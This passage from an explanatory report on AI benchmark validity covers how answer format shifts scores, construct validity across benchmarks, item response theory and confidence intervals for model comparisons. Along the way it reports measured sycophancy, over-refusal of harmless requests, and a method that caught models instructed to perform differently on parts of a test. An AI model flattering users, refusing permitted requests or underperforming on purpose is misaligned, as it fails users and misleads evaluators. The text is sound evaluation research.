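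The loss of options also doesn't easily explain some of the results. After adjustment, models did worse when they filled blanks from a list of words than when they had no list. The list should help, but the software accepted only exact matches for those answers and allowed near matches for the others. Asking models to justify their answers in a few sentences changed their scores on the questions with a word list by between −35.0 and +40.9 points. Models had to reply in a strict data format, so some of the lowest scores may reflect trouble with the instructions rather than a lack of knowledge about art.

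EduArt is better for comparing models because every model answered the same questions. The top five models scored between 94.3% and 96.5% on single-answer multiple choice, too close to tell them apart. Their averages over all seven formats ranged from 64.8% to 82.8%.

*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller differences. Scrum is a method of organising software teams, and its certification exam uses several kinds of closed question. The three models averaged about 94.5% on questions with one right option, 88.2% on questions with several, and 87.5% on true-or-false questions. But each format had only 32 questions, so a gap of seven points amounts to about two questions, and the questions differed between formats.

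Questions with several right options were harder than single-answer questions in Vilar and colleagues' Scrum study but easier, after adjustment, in EduArt. The scoring rules could explain this difference. If the right options are A and C and a model picks A, B and C, it gets 0.8 of a mark under EduArt's partial-credit rule and nothing in the Scrum study.

### Deciding how urgently a patient needs care

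A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the answer key required. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and could not ask clarifying questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave that study's 60 reference cases to six other models, separately varying the wording of the case and the form of the answer.

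| Wording of the case | Answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four clear emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| As a patient might write | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| As a patient might write | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy changed by less than six points, but the under-triage rate tripled between the lowest and highest rows. All the free-text answers that the two model judges marked as under-triage were in category C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these answers advised the patient to get help the same day and to go to the emergency department if, say, a blood sugar reading was high. The scale has no category for that advice, so the judges had to fit it to a letter, and they sometimes disagreed. For a diabetic emergency described by symptoms alone, one judge counted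 3 of 12 free-text answers as D, which means going to the emergency department, and the other counted 6. When the models had to give a letter, they chose D all 12 times.

The study can't separate a change in the models' advice from a change in how the judges marked it, because each version produced new answers. Its four emergencies are also weak evidence about emergencies in general. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, using a newly written asthma case, the effect was reversed. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but never chose it when it had to answer with a letter. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

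The direction of the effect can also depend on the model, even when the cases are the same. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on the 60 cases in patient-style wording. Free text raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by 16.7 points but lowered the larger Gemma 3 12B's by 10.0.

### Tests of safety and bias

Answer options usually help models on knowledge tests, but on safety tests one of the options may be the undesirable answer, and including it could make a model more likely to choose it. Gringras gave five models 220 questions from five benchmarks, with and without options. On the questions about sycophancy, the share of answers that didn't just go along with the user rose from 33.7% with options to 53.3% without. On MMLU, which Gringras included for comparison, accuracy fell from 85.4% with options to 76.2%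 without.

The ranking on sycophancy changed too. GPT-5.2 scored highest with answer options, at 57.1%, and improved only slightly without them, to 60.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 42.1% to 75.0% and took first place. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a model judge marked the others, so Gringras attributes the gaps to the whole measurement procedure and not to any change in how safe the models are.

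Software can also remove the options by accident. Gringras tested a set-up called map-reduce, which splits a task into parts, sends them to separate copies of a model and combines the results. The splitting step usually dropped the options, although the final step still had to choose one. Scores across four safety benchmarks fell by 7.3 points on average. When Gringras put the options back for five models on two of those benchmarks, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses and Llama 4 recovered nothing. A developer who saw only the lower scores might conclude that the set-up had made the models less safe.

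Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, compared three answer formats on 360 questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes. Three models chose an option, rated their agreement with a statement on a numerical scale, or answered freely. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three when it chose from options and the least biased when it answered freely.

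Letting the models answer freely lowered the bias scores, partly because they declined to answer more often. In one item, a boy is scared of failing maths and a girl asks to move to an advanced class. When asked who is bad at maths, Mistral chose "The boy" from the options, as the passage suggests. Without options, it replied that the passage doesn't directly say so. BBQ counts such a reply as neutral.

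In an invented example, a model is asked 100 questions whose passages don't contain the answer. With options, it says "undetermined" 60 times, gives the stereotyped answer 30 times and the opposite answer 10 times. Its bias score is 30 − 10 = 20, on a scale from −100 to 100. Without options, it declines to answer 80 times and gives 15 stereotyped answers and 5 opposite ones. The score halves to 10, but in both formats three-quarters of its definite answers follow the stereotype.

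Agreement scales hid bias in a different way, because the models often agreed strongly with some stereotyped statements and disagreed strongly with others, so their average score was near zero. The format again changed how the models ranked on 158 questions from American opinion surveys. Mistral's answers were closest to the human respondents' in the option and free-answer formats but furthest from them on the agreement scales, while Gemma 12B showed the reverse.

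All three models are small, and larger ones may give more consistent results across formats. Another language model sorted the free answers into categories and may have put too many under "undetermined". The reversals still show that a bias ranking from one format doesn't necessarily hold in others.

### Why there is no fixed discount

Subtracting a fixed number of points from a multiple-choice score does not reliably estimate what a model would get without options. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six models answered 150 questions about current news and averaged 86.9% with five options and about 71% without. Subtracting 15 points would work fairly well for that test but would be badly wrong for others. In the table, a higher score is better on every test, and the scores include lucky guesses.

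| Test | Models | With options | Without options | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric science, faulty keys removed | 3 | 90.8% | 67.3% | −23 |
| Current news | 6 | 86.9% | about 71% | −16 |
| MMLU | 5 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9 |
| Triage, patient's wording | 6 | 84.4% | 78.7% | −6 |
| Triage, original wording | 6 | 81.8% | 80.6% | −1 |
| BBQ | 5 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +5 |
| TruthfulQA | 5 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +6 |
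| Sycophancy | 5 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +20 |

Models on the same benchmark lose different amounts, so a separate discount for each benchmark wouldn't solve the problem. In the atmospheric science test, DeepSeek-V4-flash led GPT-5.5 by 8.0 points with answer options and trailed it by 6.3 when both had to compute the answer. The order also switched on the subset of problems with correct answer keys. Subtracting the same number from both scores, or reducing both by the same percentage, doesn't change which is higher.

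An average also hides changes in opposite directions. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long recordings, compares five models' multiple-choice and written answers to the same items. The model was right only with options in 19% of cases and only without them in 6%. The net difference is 13 points, but the format changed whether the model was right in 25% of cases. This comparison leaves out another 39% of cases, in which the written answer earned partial credit. On one question, all five models wrote the right answer, but four chose a more dramatic wrong option when they saw the list.

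Even a small difference in how much each of the company's models gains from the answer options could matter. In Gringras's MMLU comparison, the gain ranged from 7.0 to 11.0 points across the five models, and a four-point difference would be enough to erase B's lead of 3.0 points. On GPQA Diamond itself, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that the best model's score fell from 91% to 77%, a smaller drop than Chandak and colleagues found.

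### When multiple choice is good enough

A multiple-choice score is enough if the decision depends only on how well a model answers multiple-choice questions. The Scrum exam requires 85% to pass, and all three models in Vilar and colleagues' study scored above that on the full set of 993 practice questions. This is good evidence that they could pass a similar exam, but not that they could help run a software team.

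A multiple-choice score can also be enough to rank models that are far apart. The six models in the news study ranked in the same order with and without options, whichever grader marked the written answers. In EduArt, the two models that scored lowest on single-answer multiple choice, at 62.7% and 28.6%, also had the lowest averages across all formats. Someone drawing up a shortlist could have dropped both on the multiple-choice result alone, but would have needed the other formats to choose among the top five.

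For a buyer who needs reliable calculations, a low multiple-choice score can be enough to reject a model, but a high score isn't enough to accept one. A model that often picks the wrong answer even with the right one in front of it is unlikely to do better when it has to produce the number itself. The buyer could therefore reject Qwen-2.5-72B for its 57.0% with options, but couldn't accept Gemini 3.1 Pro on its 94.5% alone. This reasoning doesn't apply to bias or sycophancy, where models may behave better without options, or to triage, where removing the options can make results better or worse.

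Evaluators who want to keep multiple choice for its low cost can check the results by repeating a sample of the questions without options. The news researchers did this with one day's questions. The check confirmed their ranking but showed that the multiple-choice figures overstated accuracy in ordinary conversation. A sample would be less useful to the company, because its models are only six questions apart. It would have to repeat every question that works without options. Chandak and colleagues count only 126 of these in GPQA Diamond, and a three-point lead on 126 questions is about four questions.

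## Testing what a benchmark measures by comparing it with others

Suppose the company gives models A and B a second science test and B leads again. This supports the claim that B knows more science, but the support is weaker if the second test is also multiple choice, because B may just be better at picking from a list. To separate these explanations, evaluators need tests that differ in format as well as subject. They also need results from many models, since results from only two aren't enough to measure how closely two tests agree.

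### Two constructs and two methods

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to address this problem. Researchers measure every construct by every method and compare all the correlations. Testing knowledge and reasoning, each with both multiple-choice questions and written answers, would take four benchmarks.

An evaluator might run the same 50 models on all four benchmarks and calculate a rank correlation for each pair. The correlation is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table gives invented results for two possible outcomes.

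| Pair of benchmarks | What they share | If rankings follow the construct | If rankings follow the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge with options, knowledge written | Construct | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Reasoning with options, reasoning written | Construct | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge with options, reasoning with options | Format | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Knowledge written, reasoning written | Format | 0.38 | 0.68 |
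| Knowledge with options, reasoning written | Neither | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Knowledge written, reasoning with options | Neither | 0.20 | 0.22 |

If models' rankings depend mainly on the construct being tested, the two knowledge tests agree well despite their different formats, which is evidence of convergent validity. They also agree better than tests that share only a format, which is evidence of discriminant validity. Tests that share only a format correlate at about 0.40, compared with about 0.20 for tests that share neither construct nor format, so format still has some effect.

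If rankings follow the answer format, an evaluator with only the two multiple-choice tests would see a correlation of 0.72 and might conclude that models that do well on knowledge also tend to do well on reasoning. With the written tests as well, the evaluator could see that a model's rank depends more on the answer format than on what the test is about.

### A comparison of 48 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this design to existing benchmarks. They ran 53 models, including open models with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks were meant to measure capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and the other 39 aspects of safety, such as bias and refusal of harmful requests.

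Developers describe what their benchmarks measure in many ways, so the researchers gave similar descriptions a common label. For example, they labeled both a benchmark of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" as "safety detection". They then dropped eight benchmarks, leaving 48. Four were dropped because the best model barely beat the median one, and the other four because their ranking of three models differed from the one in HELM, a Stanford collection of benchmark results. Problems with the answer format probably caused the difference.

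Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models fairly consistently. Their average correlation was 0.29 higher than that of safety benchmarks with the same label. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative, so a model that did well on one bias test could easily do badly on another. Because "bias" may cover several largely unrelated tendencies, Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the tests are badly made. But a buyer who reads that a model "scores well on bias" learns little without knowing which test was used.

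Apart from summarization, benchmarks with different capability labels correlated as strongly, on average, as benchmarks with the same label. The difference between the two averages was zero to two decimal places. These rankings therefore can't show whether model B reasons better or knows more.

The researchers compared the effects of format and construct using a regression that predicted how strongly each pair of benchmarks would correlate, limited to benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension or refusal. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared label, so format was about twice as strong a predictor. When they reduced format to two categories, marked by a model judge or not, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the label coefficient fell to about zero.

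However, the only benchmarks in this comparison that use a model judge are refusal benchmarks, so the regression can't cleanly separate the effect of the judge from the effect of testing refusal. SGBench is a useful exception because its refusal test has a multiple-choice version. That version grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks rather than with the other refusal tests.

The bias benchmarks come closer to Campbell and Fiske's design, because several of them test both gender and race. If they measured "gender bias" and "racial bias", gender scores from different benchmarks should agree better than the gender and race scores from a single benchmark. But the average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores for different targets within a benchmark than between scores for the same target across benchmarks.

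### Why a bias test tracks reasoning

BBQ, the benchmark of social stereotypes, was one of the tests that seemed mislabeled. The researchers compared its accuracy score with scores on the reasoning benchmarks and the other bias benchmarks. Its average correlation with the reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with the other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

The questions suggest why. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype, but it might also do so because it misreads the passage and picks someone by default. Either way the answer is wrong, so models that reason better score higher.

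BBQ also has a bias score, which reflects whether a model's mistakes follow the stereotype, but companies more often report accuracy. BBQ accuracy was the only bias result that Desai and colleagues found in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company could therefore announce progress on bias when its new model has mainly improved at reading comprehension. Better comprehension prevents some stereotyped answers, but it doesn't guarantee fairness in tasks where the text doesn't settle the answer, such as ranking job applicants.

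Scores on DecodingTrust-Fair, another test with a bias label, were correlated with models' knowledge. In this test, a model predicts whether a person of a given age, education, race and gender earns more than $50,000 a year, and its score is worse if its predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about real inequality may therefore score worse because it predicts larger differences. The label was a better fit for OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), whose scores correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with any of the capabilities the researchers tried.

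Desai and colleagues list several limits of this method. When developers define a construct vaguely, a weak correlation may mean that a test is bad or that two good tests define the construct differently. Some useful measures also combine things that needn't go together. For instance, doctors score newborn babies on five separate signs and add up the results.

The analysis also doesn't allow for a general ability that raises scores on everything. Shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Knowledge and reasoning could similarly be separate abilities that both improve as models get larger. The test set-up may also have made them harder to tell apart, since the researchers initially allowed only five tokens for a multiple-choice answer, which left most models no room to reason in writing.

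The results don't seem to depend on older models. When the researchers split the 53 models into those released before and after October 2024, eight of their nine main results held in both groups. The estimates for the ninth were in the same direction, but the smaller samples made them uncertain.

### Item response theory

A ranking ignores which questions each model got right. Item response theory, the method exam boards use to find faulty questions, keeps that information. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. As *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains, it can estimate the models' abilities and the items' difficulties from this table at the same time. The simplest version is the one-parameter model:

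$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of getting the item right. If the ability is 1.5 and the difficulty is 0.5, the chance is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. Software adjusts all the abilities and difficulties until the results in the table are as probable as possible. It has to estimate them together, because an item counts as hard if able models miss it, and a model counts as able if it gets hard items right.

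In the one-parameter version, models that get the same number of items right on the same test always get the same ability estimate. A two-parameter version multiplies $\theta - b$ by the item's discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. In the example above, a discrimination of 2 raises the chance of a right answer from 73% to 88%, and a discrimination of 0.5 lowers it to 62%. Right answers on highly discriminating items count for more, so two models with the same accuracy can have different estimated abilities, as *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out. Model A could even get a higher estimate than B, despite six fewer right answers, if B's extra right answers came from items with low discrimination.

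Desai and colleagues used the one-parameter version to check their rankings. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them, first with one ability per model and then with a separate ability for each model on each benchmark. If both benchmarks measure the same thing, the separate abilities should hardly improve the predictions. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher predicted chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one.

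| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two capability benchmarks with the same label | 0.012 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Modelling separate abilities helped slightly less for a reasoning test and a knowledge test than for two reasoning tests. This agrees with the rankings, but the analysis assumes that each benchmark measures a single trait and that all its items discriminate equally well. The second assumption is doubtful. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested it on eight safety benchmarks and rejected it for all of them, because discrimination varied about tenfold among the items of each benchmark.

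Item response theory can also make tests shorter. An item is most informative when the model has a 50% chance of getting it right. At a 95% chance, it gives only about a fifth as much information, so many of the 198 questions probably do little to separate A from B. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose each item according to a model's earlier answers, and could estimate its full score on several benchmarks from about ten items. They also looked for models that failed easy items and passed hard ones, which helped them catch at least 80% of the models they had told to behave differently on selected parts of a test.

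### Whether refusal is a single tendency

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used factor analysis to examine how many separate tendencies account for the results on the eight benchmarks. Factor analysis is a way to look for a few hidden variables, or factors, that could explain the correlations among many tests. If two tests correlate with a factor at 0.8 and 0.7 and have nothing else in common, they should correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

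Across 134 models, one factor explained 47% of the variation in scores and three factors explained 77%. The researchers called these three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm". Two refusal tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89, so running both adds little information. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench, which lowers a model's score for refusing harmless requests. Models that refused more harmful requests therefore also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A model that refused everything would get full marks on HarmBench and zero on OR-Bench.

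Five of the eight benchmarks are supposed to test refusal of harmful requests, but only three of them were grouped under the same factor. Do-Not-Answer was grouped with TruthfulQA under truthfulness, and AdvBench with a health benchmark under contextual harm. AdvBench and the health benchmark are the only two of the eight that software marks by searching responses for set phrases, so by the reasoning behind Campbell and Fiske's design, the contextual harm factor may partly reflect the marking method.

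In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited HELM Safety, a set of safety tests whose results Stanford combines into one average. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure "harmful refusal", a model's tendency to decline dangerous requests. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, too high to tell most models apart. Only the HarmBench pass rates, which averaged 67%, still varied enough to study.

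HarmBench mixes direct requests for something harmful, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues fitted item response models to the results of 81 AI models on 398 items and used them to predict held-back answers. Their best version with one ability assigned the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of about 72%. A version with a separate ability for each kind of request reached about 77% and did better in all five repetitions.

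Copyright was the clearest exception. A model that never memorised a song can't reproduce its lyrics, so it may pass without refusing. When the researchers removed the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests still helped, but by only about one percentage point. HarmBench as a whole therefore provides strong evidence against a single refusal tendency, but that evidence is much weaker once the copyright items are excluded.

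Mixing the three kinds of request can also create misleading differences between companies. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal ability and found 13 items that one company's models passed more often than the other's. When they matched the models separately for each kind of request, only one such item remained. That doesn't rule out real differences between the companies, because they matched the models using the same items and had only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models. The audit used HELM's two model judges, so HarmBench's own marking program might give different results.

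Anyone who has each model's result on each item can run such an audit, but published totals aren't enough. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing these results as standard practice. Desai and colleagues have released their item-level results, so the developer of a new benchmark could run some of the same models on it and see which existing tests it resembles.

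### General ability, size and release date

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined the general ability that Desai and colleagues left out. An ordinary factor analysis of 19 tasks on a public leaderboard found one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. The number of parameters in a model statistically explained almost half of the differences in this factor, so the apparent general capability was partly a measure of size. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size doesn't fully explain why scores on the tasks are correlated.

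Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several capabilities and scores rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The dominant factor split into two large ones, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. A version with the curve but no term for size gave almost the same result, so the curve seems to be responsible for the split. When predicting scores on unseen tasks, the new model had an average error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method, but the difference was not statistically significant. The approach is promising, but it hasn't yet shown that the separate capabilities are real.

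Developers often don't publish the size of their newest models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead to study economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and tasks that require tools. The data came from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in July 2026 and covered 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, four of them economic. Some configurations were the same model run at different effort settings.

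Zhu's structural test found that the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. In a three-factor analysis of all 12 benchmarks, one factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation. It tracked release date about as closely as Kearns's factor tracked size. The second factor explained less than would be expected from random numbers, so Zhu rejected it under a rule chosen in advance.

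The predictive test seemed to give a different result. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. The plain average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, while three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but larger than chance would easily produce. It reversed with another family of prediction methods, though these were less accurate overall.

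The two results conflict less than they seem to, because three factors also predicted the eight non-economic benchmarks better. The leaderboard contains some information that a single average misses, but the test doesn't link that information to economic work. When predicting each economic benchmark, Zhu also kept the other three among the predictors. Hiding all four at once would have been a harder test of whether they measure something distinct.

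Zhu recommends that developers run both tests on a new benchmark. For buyers, it is more useful to compare models released at about the same time, because a leaderboard that mixes old and new models mostly shows that the new ones are better, regardless of what each column is meant to measure.

### The case for rankings

One response to the difficulty of interpreting scores is to use them only to rank models. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings are "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. He accepts the usual criticisms but observes that benchmarks have still driven progress, and he thinks stable rankings help explain why.

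Hardt's best evidence comes from image recognition. Researchers compared results on ImageNet, the main benchmark of the 2010s, with results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Popular models ranked in largely the same order on both. Other researchers built ImageNot, a dataset that resembled ImageNet only in size, and trained the leading model designs of the period on it from scratch. These designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. But accuracy figures differed even between similar datasets.

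Some evidence from language models supports this view. Zhu found that the 12 benchmarks on the leaderboard all correlated positively with one another, at 0.79 on average, and Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks ranked models similarly whatever their labels. The same evidence suggests that these rankings reflect general ability, model size or release date more than any particular skill. Safety benchmarks with the same label may not rank models even roughly alike. Changing the answer format can also reverse the order of two models, as it did for DeepSeek-V4-flash and GPT-5.5 on the atmospheric science calculations.

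Hardt is also more cautious about language models. The ImageNot researchers controlled every model's training data, but nobody outside a company knows how much its language model was trained on material relevant to a test. A worse model may score higher because it had more of this training. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before testing, which makes their preparation more equal. Rankings that combine many tasks are also less stable, and adding weak models to some popular multi-task rankings can change the order at the top.

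Even a strong correlation between two benchmarks often doesn't settle which of two models with similar scores is better. If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.79 means that the benchmarks put about four in five pairs of models in the same order. Most of the remaining pairs will be models with similar scores, such as A and B. The company would have a better case for putting B first if B also led on several other science tests, including some without answer options. A hospital would still need to know whether B is good enough to use at all, which it can't learn from a ranking.

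## Calculating the uncertainty of a score

If the company had used a different 198 questions of the same kind, A and B would probably not have scored exactly 84.8% and 87.9%. They might also score differently if they answered the same questions again. A confidence interval estimates how large such chance differences could be, but an evaluator must first decide which kinds of difference matter.

### These questions or questions like them

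The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things that a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions that could have been on the test. If A always gives the same answer to the same question, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 84.8%, but its generalized accuracy is still uncertain because the 198 questions are only a sample.

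A developer checking whether an update broke anything on an in-house test needs benchmark accuracy. Most people who cite a score care about generalized accuracy, because people at work will ask the model questions other than those 198. The choice can change the conclusion of a comparison between models. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond but not in generalized accuracy.

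The usual formulas calculate the uncertainty of generalized accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from an infinite "super-population" of questions. This assumption is convenient but inaccurate, because benchmark authors write the questions they can think of and keep the ones that pass their checks. The interval therefore applies to questions that the same process might have produced, and a claim about science in general still needs the other evidence on the ladder of claims.

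### An interval for one score

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. When every mark is 0 or 1, it depends only on the score $p$ and the number of questions $n$:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A's standard error is $\sqrt{0.848 \times 0.152 / 198}$, or about 2.5 percentage points. The average of many independent marks roughly follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. A's 95% confidence interval is therefore 84.8% plus or minus 5.0 points, or roughly 80% to 90%. B's interval is 83.3% to 92.4%.

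The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the model's true accuracy. The error shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving A's margin would take four times as many questions, or 792.

### Comparing two models question by question

The simplest way to compare A and B is to combine their standard errors:

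$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}.$$

This gives about 3.4 points, so B's lead of 3.0 points has a margin of about 6.8. But the calculation treats the models as if they had taken different tests, when they answered the same questions. Both are likely to get a hard question wrong, so if the test happened to contain more hard questions than usual, both scores would be lower but the difference between them might hardly change.

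A paired comparison removes this shared luck. The evaluator gives each question a 1 if only B got it right, a −1 if only A did, and a 0 if the models did equally well. Suppose B alone is right on 12 questions and A alone on 6, while both are right on 162 and both wrong on 18. The average of these values is $6/198$, the same 3.0 points. With $b$ for the questions only B got right and $a$ for those only A got right, the standard error is very nearly

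$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b + a) - \frac{(b-a)^2}{n}}.$$

This comes to 2.1 points, and the margin falls from 6.8 to about 4.2. The interval for B's lead runs from −1.2 to 7.2 points, which includes zero, so the lead is not statistically significant. That doesn't show the models are equal, since a true lead of 7 points and a true deficit of 1 point would fit the data equally well.

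Treating the questions as coin tosses gives the same answer without the bell curve. If the models were equally good, each of the 18 questions on which they differ would be as likely to favour A as B. Eighteen tosses of a fair coin split 12–6 or more unevenly about 24% of the time, which is too often to treat B's lead as proof that B is better.

Other splits of the same totals, such as the two extremes, give different margins.

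| Only B right | Only A right | Margin in points | 95% interval for B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.6 to 5.4 |
| 12 | 6 | 4.2 | −1.2 to 7.2 |
| 30 | 24 | 7.3 | −4.2 to 10.3 |

A lead of six is significant only if the models' results differ on at most eight questions. In the last row, pairing widens the margin because each model tends to fail where the other succeeds. That is unlikely in practice. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' scores on individual questions. A reader who has only the totals can use this range in another of Miller's formulas, where $r$ is the correlation:

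$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}.$$

The margin for A and B would then be between 3.7 and 5.7 points. (The 12–6 split corresponds to a correlation of 0.62.) So even without the individual results, we can tell that a 3.0-point lead is probably too small to count as proof.

Some evaluators instead compare the two models' separate intervals. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals don't overlap. This rule produces few false alarms, but it misses real differences between models that took the same test. In the first row of the table, A's and B's intervals overlap for most of their length, yet the interval for the difference excludes zero.

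### Questions that come in groups

These formulas treat each question as separate evidence. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller adjusts for this with a clustered standard error:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g} D_g^2}.$$

To find $D_g$, the evaluator subtracts the average mark for the whole test from each mark in group $g$ and adds up the results. These differences partly cancel out if a model's marks within a group are mixed, but they build up and increase the error if it gets every question about a passage right or every one wrong. To compare two models, the evaluator applies the same method to the difference between their marks on each question.

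Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the adjustment roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the adjustment raised the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.51.

For groups of equal size, a rule of thumb from survey research is to multiply the standard error by

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

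where $m$ is the number of questions per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between marks in the same group. If the 198 questions were about 66 passages, with three questions each and a $\rho$ of 0.5, A's standard error would rise from 2.5 points to 3.6. If $\rho$ were 1, the three questions about a passage would always get the same mark, and the test would be no more informative than one with 66 questions.

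Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of grouping on GSM-Symbolic, which turns school arithmetic problems into templates and fills each one with different names and numbers. Over repeated draws, scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The standard deviation rose to 9.2 points when the 100 problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. Intervals that ignored this grouping stayed about the same width and contained the true score only 51% of the time. A developer who tests each new version of a model on such a subset could easily mistake a chance gain of ten points for progress.

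The standard adjustments fail when there are only a few groups. Qiu tried a cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole groups at random many times and measures how much the score varies. With ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. With 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks from a single software project, the intervals never contained the true score, because one project provides no information about how much projects differ.

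Qiu estimates $\rho$ from earlier results and uses it to widen the interval. With ten variants per template and a $\rho$ of 0.74, the interval becomes 2.8 times as wide. The correction raised the share of intervals that contained the true score to at least 93% on both benchmarks. It worked less well when a model got credit for solving a problem in any of 16 attempts, so evaluators who use that kind of score need a different correction.

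### Running the test more than once

A model's answers can vary between runs because it chooses words partly at random. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists other causes, including small differences in how hardware performs the same calculation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this variation prediction noise, and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. Miller shows that they simply add up. If a model answers each question $K$ times and its score on a question is the average, then

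$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the model's chance of getting a particular question right. $\text{Var}(x)$ measures how much that chance differs between questions, and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance between runs on the same question. Running each question more times reduces only the second term.

In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so $\text{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and $\sigma^2$ is 1/6. On a test of 198 questions, the standard error would be as follows.

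| Runs | Standard error in points |
|---|---|
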